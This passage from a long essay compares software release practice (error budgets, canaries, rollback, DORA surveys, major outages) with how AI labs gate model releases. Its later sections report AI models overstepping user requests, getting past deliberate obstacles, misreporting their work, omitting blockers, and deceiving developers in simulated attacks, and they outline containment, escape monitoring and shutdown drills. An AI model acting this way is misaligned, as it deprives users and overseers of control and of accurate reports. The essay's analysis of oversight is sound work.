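Canaries also limit how much of the budget a bad release uses. A version of the game that failed 20% of requests would produce about 300 errors in an hour if it were released to everyone, which would use up 30% of the budget. Thurgood's policy requires a formal investigation of any incident that uses more than 20%. If the same version received only 5% of the traffic, it would produce about 15 errors in an hour, or 1.5% of the budget. Developers who want to keep releasing features therefore have their own reason to test carefully.

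A service can allow some errors because a customer's phone and internet connection also fail sometimes. Google's *Embracing Risk* points out that someone with a 99% reliable phone can't tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% one. The extra reliability costs money and slows down new features. Roth adds that a team that greatly exceeds its target may not be taking enough risks.

An error budget has some features of a strong gate. Managers set the criterion in advance, an automated system rather than someone with a career at stake measures the results, and the engineers who run the service can refuse further releases if the company backs them. But the budget reverses the burden of proof, since developers can keep releasing until the evidence shows too much harm. A team that keeps exceeding its budget can also try to avoid the limit by asking for a lower reliability target.

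The error budget counts errors without measuring how bad they are. Google gives the example of a contacts app in which one fault stops some profile pictures from loading and another shows one person's private contacts to somebody else. Both might affect the same number of requests, but the leak would justify taking the whole service offline. A leak may not even be counted as an error, because the server still returns a successful response.

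### Rolling back quickly

Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises engineers to "roll back first and diagnose afterward" when a release goes wrong, because customers would otherwise suffer for as long as the investigation takes.

One way to make rollback fast is to keep the old version running. *Blue Green Deployment* (2010) describes a team with two sets of machines, called blue and green, that are as alike as possible. Customers use blue while the team runs its final tests on green. A router, which directs incoming requests, then sends everyone to green. If something goes wrong, the team switches the router back to blue, where the old version is still installed.

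Blue-green deployment needs twice as many machines. In its basic form, it moves every customer at once, so a bad version reaches all of them before the team can react. Teams can avoid this by using the router to shift traffic gradually, with green as the canary and blue as the control group.

AWS more often replaces the software on its existing machines, taking at most a third of them out of service at a time. Some teams install new versions on only 5% of the machines at a time, but roll back up to a third at a time.

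### Why stored data makes rollback harder

Switching the router back restores the old program, but the new one may already have changed the data that both use. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a new version that compresses files to save space. If the team rolls back, the old version can't read the compressed files, so the service can fail even if each version works on its own.

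Amazon's engineers avoid this by making such a change in two releases. Suppose the shop wants to store its orders in a new format. The first release lets every machine read the new format, but the machines still write the old one. If this release causes trouble, the team can safely undo it, because no orders exist in the new format yet. With the second release, the machines start writing the new format. The team can undo this release too, because the previous version can read both formats.

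The team can't undo both releases, because the original version couldn't read the newest orders. AWS therefore waits between the two releases, usually for a few days, and checks that the first has reached every machine. The software must also still be able to read the old format until a separate program has converted every old order.

Rollback can fail even when a change looks trivial and stores no data. In another example from AWS, two servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are still running. An engineer changes the interval to ten seconds, and the code review shows only one changed number. During the release, a server with the old version waits five seconds, receives no signal, treats the other server as failed and closes the connection.

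The engineers look for such problems by installing the new version on about half of the machines in a test system, then on all of them, and then putting the old version back in the same way. At each stage they send realistic requests and check for errors. This works only if the test system resembles the real one. One Amazon service passed its tests and then failed in live use because each part of the test system had a single server, so the old and new versions had never run side by side.

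A system may not return to its original state after a rollback, so Amazon's engineers deliberately roll back new versions of the DynamoDB database in testing, according to Amazon's paper on the database (quoted in Willison, 2022).

### Version, data and consequences

Reversing a release can mean restoring the previous version of the software, restoring the data the release changed, or undoing its consequences. Suppose a later update to the shop's website has a bug that removes apartment numbers from delivery addresses, and nobody notices for a day.

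Restoring the version is easy. The team turns off a flag or switches the router, and new orders have complete addresses again within minutes.

Restoring the data takes more work, because the damaged addresses are still in the database. The team could load a backup from the day before, but that would also delete every order since. Repairing only the damaged records would be better, but it is possible only if the shop kept the missing information somewhere, perhaps in copies of the confirmation emails. *Blue Green Deployment* suggests two precautions for a switch between versions. The team can send each transaction to both sets of machines, so that the old set stays up to date, or let customers look but not make changes until it has checked the new version.

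Neither of these brings back a parcel that a driver has left at the wrong door. The shop can apologize and pay for a replacement, which is enough for most orders but not for a birthday present or urgent medicine. With the leaked contacts, Google can restore the old version and correct its records, but it can't make the other user forget what they saw.

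## Whether frequent small releases are safer

Many software engineers believe that releasing small changes often causes less trouble than saving them up for a large release and a formal review. They support this with an argument about the size of releases and more than a decade of surveys.

### The argument for small releases

Suppose a team has written 100 changes, and each has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would break the service. If the team releases them all together, the chance that the release fails is

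1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A team that makes 100 changes, each with a 1% chance of being faulty, should expect one faulty change whether it releases them together or one at a time. Releasing them separately lowers the chance that any given release fails, but small releases prevent faults only if they improve the changes themselves. They may well do so, since a colleague can read 20 lines of code more carefully than 2,000, and developers can learn from early changes before they write the later ones.

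Small releases have a clearer advantage once something breaks. A team that released one change knows where to start looking, but if it released 100, the cause could be any one of them or a conflict within any of 4,950 possible pairs. Engineers can narrow the search by repeatedly testing half of the remaining changes, which takes about seven tests if a single change is at fault and the failure is easy to reproduce. Rolling back the large release would also withdraw up to 99 good changes, so managers may prefer to leave it in place while someone writes a fix.

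Restoring service quickly limits the harm from the faults that remain:

hours of downtime = releases × share that fail × hours to restore each.

A team that releases once a month, with a quarter of its releases failing and each failure taking eight hours to repair, has three failures and 24 hours of downtime a year. A team that releases 250 times a year, with 4% of its releases failing and each failure taking half an hour to repair, has ten failures but only five hours of downtime. This comparison treats every hour of downtime as equally bad.

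Supporters of frequent small releases also argue that approval from outside the team does little good. Many companies send changes to a change advisory board, a committee that may meet only every two weeks. DORA, a research group now part of Google Cloud, argues that developers save up changes while they wait for such a board, so releases become larger and fail more often. If managers respond by adding approvals, the releases grow again. Board members may also be too far from the work to understand what a change will do. DORA recommends automated tests and review by a colleague, which still prevents people from approving their own changes.

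### The surveys behind *Accelerate*

The best-known evidence comes from *Accelerate* (2018), a book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, whose research project became DORA. They ran a yearly survey of people who work with software from 2014 to 2017 and collected about 23,000 responses from more than 2,000 organizations.

Survey respondents reported how often their team released changes, how long a finished change took to reach users, how long the team needed to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes failed (the change failure rate). Teams that did well on speed tended to do well on reliability too, which contradicted the common belief that a company has to trade one for the other.

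Teams that needed approval from a manager or board outside the team released less often and took longer to deliver changes and restore service. Their change failure rate was neither better nor worse.

That result does not fully fit the argument. If outside approval leads to larger releases, and larger releases fail more often, then teams with approval boards should have had a higher change failure rate. The effect of size may be weak, or the boards may have caught enough faults to offset it. DORA's later guidance, which draws on its 2019 survey, does report a link between heavy approval processes and more failures.

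### What the surveys leave open

DORA asks people to estimate "approximately what percentage" of their changes degrade service and then need a repair or rollback. A team with good monitoring may report more failures than a team that learns of problems only when customers complain. People can also misjudge their own work. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) cites an experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19% while the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient.

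Forsgren and her colleagues reply that company records have gaps too, and that a few dishonest answers would not produce a consistent pattern among thousands of people. But respondents' mistakes may not be independent, because someone who is proud of their team's modern methods might overestimate both its speed and its reliability.

Even accurate answers would not show that frequent releases make software reliable. A team may release often because its software was already reliable and easy to change. *Accelerate* reports testing only relationships that earlier theory had predicted, and similar patterns appeared in several years and many industries. This makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't show whether frequent releases or reliability came first.

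Forsgren and her colleagues also recruited through mailing lists and social media and asked people to share the survey, so they probably reached more teams interested in these methods than a random sample would have. Companies also choose whether to have a board, and a bank may have one because its systems are old and its mistakes are expensive. If the board brings the bank's failure rate down to that of a company with simpler software, a survey will find no link between boards and failures even though the board prevents some. DORA's more recent analyses try to compare respondents in similar circumstances, but they can adjust only for circumstances that DORA measured.

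In 2025, DORA sorted survey respondents into seven groups. Two of them, with nearly 40% of the sample, combined fast delivery with stable software, and DORA took this as powerful evidence that the trade-off between speed and stability is a "myth". Another 15% released more slowly than most but also had stable software, good products and low levels of burnout, so fast delivery is not necessary for stability.

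Most teams are some way from the ideal of many tiny releases and instant repair:

| Respondents' estimates in DORA's 2025 survey | Share |
|---|---|
| Release several times a day, on demand | 16% |
| Release less than once a month | 24% |
| Restore service in less than an hour | 21% |
| Need more than a day to restore service | 43% |
| More than 16% of changes fail | 38% |

*The New Change Management*, by the research firm Forrester, reports that sending every change to an approval board, regardless of risk, had no link with better availability, better business results or a lower change failure rate. Effective change management, however, had one of the study's strongest correlations with availability. A company can coordinate changes, assess their risks and keep records without having a committee review every change.

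Forrester's positive finding also has a weakness, because managers are more likely to call a process effective when their systems have been working well. But it is useful for showing a limit of *Accelerate*, which compared central approval with approval inside the team and did not test whether companies should have an approval process at all.

Neither study tested anything like NASA's gates. A board that meets every two weeks may have only minutes to review each change, and most of the changes are harmless, while NASA's reviewers examine a single project in depth. DORA itself allows for senior approval when a company must weigh speed to market against business risk.

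### Faster coding, less stable releases

AI coding assistants help developers write changes much faster, so their adoption has provided an accidental test of whether speed and stability go together. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput, its measure of how quickly changes reach users, and a 7.2% rise in instability. Instability combines the change failure rate with the share of releases that are unplanned repairs.

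DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people the following summer, and 90% of them used AI at work. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) noted that AI adoption was now linked to higher throughput but was still linked to instability. DORA reported the 2025 effects on a different scale, so it is hard to tell whether the link with instability had grown stronger or weaker. Of the ten outcomes DORA studied, instability had the second-strongest link with AI adoption, after individual effectiveness.

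DORA looked for signs that AI adoption reduced the damage from unstable releases and found none. These releases were still associated with worse products and more burnout. This weakens the argument for accepting more failures if AI also helps engineers make repairs quickly.

DORA's researchers don't think this refutes the case for small releases. Google Cloud (2025) explains that more changes lead to instability when a company lacks strong automated tests and fast feedback. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved first, because companies are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second". AI also makes it easy to write a lot of code at once, and DORA suspected in 2024 that changes were getting bigger. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes developers dealing with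 oversized changes at the start of 2026. If bigger changes caused the instability, these teams had stopped making small changes, and releasing more often was not enough by itself to keep their software stable.

DORA has no newer survey to settle the matter. Circei (2026) reports in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* that the group announced it would not run one in 2026. Circei's company sells software that measures engineering teams. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) relies on the 2025 results but adds a hypothetical example. A company goes from 50 releases a year, with 5% failing, to 56 releases, with 6% failing. If each failure lasts four hours and costs $100,000 an hour, the yearly cost of downtime rises by about a third, from $1 million to about $1.34 million.

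Activity records avoid some of the problems with surveys. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) use 300 million events from 718 companies, including code changes and calendar entries. Companies adopted AI tools at different times, so the two Harvard economists could compare changes at companies that had adopted them with changes at companies that had not yet. Developers became more productive, but companies' output did not rise as much. With AI agents, which can carry out longer tasks by themselves, reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Review by a colleague, which DORA recommends instead of review by a board, can therefore become a bottleneck too.

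Companies appear to be adapting. An analysis in Confident Commit, a newsletter from the software-testing company CircleCI, covered more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. The success rate on the main version of teams' code had recovered from a five-year low, though most teams were not delivering faster. These runs mostly check code before release, so they don't measure how many faults reached users. At Spotify, AI more than doubled the number of changes developers merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity.

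### Three outages

The change failure rate, like an error budget, doesn't measure how bad each failure is, so averages across thousands of teams provide little information about the worst releases.

In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital prepared new software for a stock exchange program that began on 1 August. Its engineers installed the code on seven of eight servers but missed the last one. The new code reused a flag that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg, which was still present on the eighth server. jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* quotes the regulator's account of what followed. The seven updated servers handled customers' orders correctly. The eighth kept sending new orders to the market regardless of how many shares it had already traded, because engineers had earlier moved the code that kept count. Knight had no written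 procedure requiring anyone to check the installation.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight Capital sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, according to the SEC, the American securities regulator. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. In the first 45 minutes of trading, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, Compliance Week reports. Knight lost more than $460 million. Its risk-monitoring tool could not stop orders automatically when losses passed a limit, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, and it later paid a $12 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

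Knight's release lacked most of what makes gradual release safe. Old and new versions ran side by side, as in a canary release, but Knight had no alarm that compared them. It had also kept the unused Power Peg code for years and then reused its flag. Rolling back, which is standard advice, made things worse. While looking for the cause, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Orders still arrived with the flag set, so Power Peg started running on those servers too. Rolling back before diagnosing the problem is sensible only if the team has checked that the old version can handle what the new one left behind.

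**CrowdStrike, 2024.** CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. Early on 19 July, it sent customers a small data file describing suspicious behavior to look for. The file made the program look for a 21st value in a list of 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses.

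CrowdStrike did not follow the method here. It released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version behind. But it sent data files like this one to everybody at once to respond quickly to new attacks. The file passed an automated check because the check had a bug. A canary release to a few thousand computers would have exposed the fault within minutes, since the machines crashed almost immediately. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files.

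On 29 May 2025, Google Cloud added new code to the system that checks whether customers' requests are within their limits. It released the code region by region without problems, because no customer policy yet used the faulty part. On 12 June, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and the checking system crashed in every region, disrupting services including Spotify and Discord.

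Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and used a kill switch to turn off the faulty part, finishing about 40 minutes after the outage began. In one of the largest regions, recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes because so many servers restarted together that they overloaded a database. Google recorded the whole incident as lasting more than seven hours.

Google wrote in its incident report that a feature flag would have let it catch the problem before customers did. By that account, Google had not fully followed its own method. But the method itself is also limited, because the engineers did release the code gradually, and two weeks without trouble gave them no evidence about code that had never run.

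All three companies were less careful with a setting or a data file than with a new program. AWS's gradual rollout of flag changes is a sensible response. Supporters of continuous delivery can fairly point out that such precautions would have greatly reduced the damage in each case, but they should say in advance which precautions the method requires. Otherwise they can blame any outage on a skipped precaution, as defenders of phase gates can with Challenger, and no outage could count against the method.

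The case for frequent small releases is strongest for ordinary online services, where someone notices a fault, engineers can repair it, and most of the harm stops once it is repaired. DORA's question about failed changes covers only faults like these. Respondents can't count failures that nobody has noticed, and their answers don't show how much harm remained after the repair.

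## Whether AI labs release like software firms or aerospace firms

The leading AI labs combine the software and aerospace approaches. They release often and learn from what users do, a practice they may have inherited from the software industry, since they sell hosted models through websites and apps and many of their engineers have worked at software companies. But they also hold a model at gates of their own when they think it could do severe harm.

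### What the labs took from software

Google's engineers were applying canaries and rollback to machine learning well before ChatGPT. *The ML Test Score* (2017), by Eric Breck and colleagues at Google, lists 28 tests for teams that run a learned model in a live product. Two of them check whether the team tries each new model on a small share of traffic first and whether it can return quickly and safely to an earlier model. A team gets half a point for doing a test by hand and a full point for automating it. Its final score is the lowest of its scores in four areas, so excellent data can't make up for missing monitoring.

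Breck and colleagues recommended canaries because developers often change the code that trains a model more quickly than the code that runs it, so a new model may not work on the existing servers. A canary can reveal that fault within minutes, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a model would help somebody build a weapon.

OpenAI tried a different kind of gradual release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. It published larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. Between releases, OpenAI and its partners looked for misuse and studied how well people and programs could recognize the model's writing. By November they had found no strong evidence of misuse, and two researchers had published a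 reproduction of the largest version.

A website's staged rollout gives the same version to more users at each step, so each step provides evidence about the next. OpenAI instead published a more capable model at each step, and a few months of harmless use of a small model is fairly weak evidence about a large one. The company also could not have rolled back a release, because anyone could download the weights.

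OpenAI later made gradual release a general principle, called iterative deployment. It releases each generation of models to the public and uses what it learns to prepare the next. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company argues that releasing this way teaches it about safety and misuse from real use, gives society time to adapt, and brings people the benefits sooner. OpenAI once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single jump, and it was very cautious with GPT-2 partly to practice for that moment. It now expects a series of steadily more capable systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

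OpenAI cannot predict everything that people will ask a chatbot to do, just as Doctor FootCare could not predict how its shoppers would react. To that extent, iterative deployment rests on the same sound argument as a canary release. OpenAI has also used rollback, most famously for an update to GPT-4o in 2025. But iterative deployment has another purpose that a canary release does not, which is to give society time to adapt. That is a reason to release a model even if the lab expects to learn nothing from the release.

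Faster releases leave less time for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its most powerful models, rather than the months they once had. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published the same month, explains that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI had therefore built automated tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence", while keeping some slower examinations by experts. Automated tests are good at repeating known checks on every version but worse at discovering kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, which experts need time to find.

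By autumn 2026, new models were appearing every few weeks. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists posts on an update to two GPT-6 models (7 October), GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October) and GPT-6 Cyber (5 November). OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra is an addendum to its report on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Boeing similarly certified the 737 MAX as an amendment to the approval of an older 737. Building on an earlier review saves reviewers from repeating work, but they have to know what has changed.

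AI labs release at a pace much closer to a software company's than to NASA's. About eight years passed between the Roman telescope's gate B and its launch readiness review. A lab that releases often may still have gates, though, because it can prepare several models at once.

### Capability thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared early versions of the policies written by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It found that all three companies planned to test models during training and both before and after release, and that they set conditions for halting development or deployment if their safeguards were too weak. An ordinary software team has no such policy. It fixes bugs it finds before release, but it doesn't usually ask whether the finished product would be too capable.

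OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. A High model could make existing ways to cause severe harm easier, and a Critical model could create new ones. A High model must have adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model must also have them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

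Like OpenAI's requirements, DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, is stricter where a failure could do more damage. But DO-178C sets specific objectives and requires independent checks for some of them, whereas OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and decides for itself what is sufficient.

Aviation also has a target for how rare a catastrophic failure must be. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), a companion policy written to satisfy Californian and European rules, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI does not state how unlikely such an incident must be. A number might not help much, since Butler and Finelli found that testing could not confirm one even for aircraft software. Confirming one for an AI model would be harder still, because some users deliberately search for requests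 that will get past its safeguards, so failures don't arrive at random.

OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. It then considers other evidence, such as expert testers' results, and makes a "holistic judgment". It treats the abilities seen in any one round of testing as a minimum, because someone may later get more out of the model with better tools. It has sometimes applied the stricter rules because it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. That rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is below the threshold, at least for deciding which rules apply.

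OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra. A lab can therefore still release a model that reaches the top threshold, but it has to do more work first, and the quality of the gate depends on how well somebody checks that work.

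The other two labs use similar thresholds but different approval arrangements. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic would refer high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. At one threshold, Anthropic also planned to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. Google DeepMind used alert thresholds, which are set so that a model reaches them before the danger is serious. Once a model reached one, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council would review and approve a response plan.

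### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the lab process closest to NASA's sequence of phases. The company divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

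During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model in a separate computing environment and monitoring it, because the company doesn't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. Before employees can use the model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors would detect it if it didn't. Before public release, the company runs more tests and examines the alerts from staff use. Outside groups also test its most capable models. OpenAI is prepared to stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

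As at NASA, reviewers use the evidence from one phase to help them decide about the next. But NASA's reviewers can examine a spacecraft's design before anyone builds it, while a lab has to train a model to find out what it will do. The first of OpenAI's three stages therefore begins with a model that may already be dangerous or become dangerous during the next month of training.

OpenAI had addressed this part of the problem two months earlier in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026). It proposed that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured,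 defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it down until each part rests on evidence. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model can't harm anyone outside the lab. The authors could support it with three smaller claims:

- The model can't reach the internet. The evidence might be a month of attempts by other models to break out.
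- If it did reach the internet, a monitor would notice. The evidence might be the share of staged escapes that the monitor caught.
- Staff could then stop the model before it did much damage. The evidence might be timed drills.

A reviewer can challenge any of these. The models used for the escape attempts may have been weaker than the one in training, or the staged escapes may have been too easy to spot. The format makes such gaps easier to find but doesn't prevent them. For example, Boeing's argument for rating a failure of MCAS as "major" depended on pilots reacting within seconds.

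Of the changes OpenAI has suggested, requiring a safety case before a run can continue would do the most to shift the burden of proof. This is still mostly a plan. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, since models become more complex in unexpected ways as they become more capable. It was still working on a framework to turn its early guidelines into rules.

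### The model that OpenAI held back

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior.

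The model had also become more deceptive. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it would go beyond what the user had asked without asking for further directions. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model did not always accurately report what it had done. Jain told the Journal that the model had performed worse than the previous version on two safety tests, which the Journal did not name.

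An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but it may also try to get past obstacles that are there on purpose, such as a request for a password. If it then gives a false account of its work, the user is unlikely to find out. Because persistence and overstepping are closely related, OpenAI could not simply remove the unwanted behavior as Doctor FootCare removed its coupon box.

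The cancellation is the best evidence so far that a lab's gate can stop a product. It came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Kanchwala describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

The decision is less informative about the standard OpenAI applied. A canary release compares a new version with the old one, which is a sensible way to notice that something has got worse but doesn't establish that the old version was safe. On the day of the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation,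 although it also attacked targets it had described as real.

OpenAI said it would keep building on the same base model while it worked on the faults, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Instructions added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

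Inaccurate reporting was one of the faults that led to GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation. Releasing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a partial remedy may have been reasonable, much as NASA lets some projects pass a gate with conditions. But the public accounts of the cancellation don't give a score that GPT-6.1 Astra had to reach, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard or a slightly different one.

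### Who judges and who can refuse

The table compares the usual arrangements. It simplifies all three, and OpenAI's practice is the main basis for the last column.

| | Aircraft program | Web service | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | The regulator | The team that runs the service | The lab, within broad legal duties |
| Who judges the evidence | The regulator, partly through the manufacturer's staff | Colleagues and automated alarms | The lab's safety staff, with some outside testers |
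| Who can refuse | The regulator | Engineers or the deployment software | The lab's leaders |
| If the evidence is unclear | Wait | Release to a few users and watch | For severe risks, add safeguards or wait; for others, release and watch |
| If the product fails in use | The regulator can ground the fleet | The team rolls back | The lab can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards. It can recommend approval, more tests or stronger safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. On paper this resembles NASA's arrangement, and both organizations write their own rules.

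OpenAI's gate differs from NASA's in two important ways. NASA's review board is independent of the project, while the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are leaders at the company. The NASA official who decides may also feel pressure to launch, but the agency doesn't earn revenue from the telescope or lose customers to a rival if it is late. In this respect OpenAI's gate is closer to Cooper's stage-gate system, in which the managers who control a company's money also decide which products go ahead.

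In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and procedures for disputes and publication. An assessor on site may see unfavorable results that a company would leave out of a presentation. The FAA had no such view of Boeing's simulator tests. Under OpenAI's framework, however, the company's leadership still makes the final decision.

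OpenAI can also change its criteria. Several executives and the Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process. The company presents important changes to the board's safety committee, then publishes them with its reasons within 30 days of making them, so a new rule could apply for a month before anyone outside the company knew about it.

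OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This reason would fail the test suggested earlier, that a reason for a change should still make sense if the project were on schedule. OpenAI has promised to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from another company's model, withholding a similar one prevents less harm. But a competitor's release is not evidence that OpenAI's model is safe, and the FAA would not relax a rule for Boeing because Airbus had ignored it.

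Competition puts pressure on the other promises too. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi expects companies to face "dramatic competitive pressures" to compromise on keeping people in control of AI agents. Anthropic has already loosened its policy. Time reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its central promise to stop training a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic could make that change on its own, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can only lobby for a weaker rule.

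The labs sometimes have good reasons to revise a policy. They are still learning about the risks, and a threshold written in 2023 may be a poor guide to a model trained in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework while strengthening its safeguards. NASA and the FAA also change their rules. But when the same company writes the rules, builds the product and needs the revenue, outsiders can't easily tell whether a new rule is better or just more convenient for the company.

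Laws have started to limit this freedom slightly. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it removed the risk that a model might persuade or manipulate people and left it to usage rules and investigations. But the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as a risk to assess, and OpenAI included it in the framework it wrote to satisfy that code. The company still calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand, so it largely follows the software method for this risk.

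In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article for the AI policy publication Transformer, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for cancelling Astra 6.1, because the decision suggested that the company took its duty to limit harm seriously. He doubts that it was a publicity stunt, since investors had been reacting badly to news of safety problems. But he finds it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was making the decision at all.

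Some of Jackson's reasons concern OpenAI, which had failed to contain its models during testing and had been slow to disclose one of the resulting incidents. His broader argument would apply to any lab. A company earns more if it has the best model on the market, and its competitors may use a delay to get ahead. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

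This objection holds even if OpenAI decided correctly. Morton Thiokol's managers made the right decision about Challenger at first, then reversed it under pressure. A lab's leaders could do the same with the next model, and under present arrangements people outside the company might not know. The case for an outside judge is therefore strong, though a new AI regulator would probably depend on the labs at first, as the FAA depended on Boeing when certifying the 737 MAX.

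OpenAI agrees with part of Jackson's proposal. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. Someone independent would then judge the evidence. Jackson's proposal would also let the government block a release.

### Access for trusted users

Labs sometimes limit a powerful model to people they have chosen. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking in October 2026, only selected users could use it. Anthropic also limited access when it began its Mythos series in April, giving the first model to organizations that maintain important software so that they could fix security flaws before attackers had a similar tool. OpenAI has two programs for vetted users, Daybreak for people who defend computer systems and Rosalind for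 life sciences researchers.

Giving a model to a small group of trusted users before everyone else looks like a canary release, except in how the group is chosen. An engineer picks canary users at random so that they will be representative, while a lab picks trusted users because they differ from the rest.

For a dangerous model, a random canary would be a poor safeguard. Suppose a lab gives the model to 1% of accounts. An attacker who opens 300 accounts has a chance of

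1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

of getting the model on at least one of them, and one is enough. A canary's small size offers little protection against someone who is trying to get in. Checking who people are and what they intend to do makes such an attack much harder.

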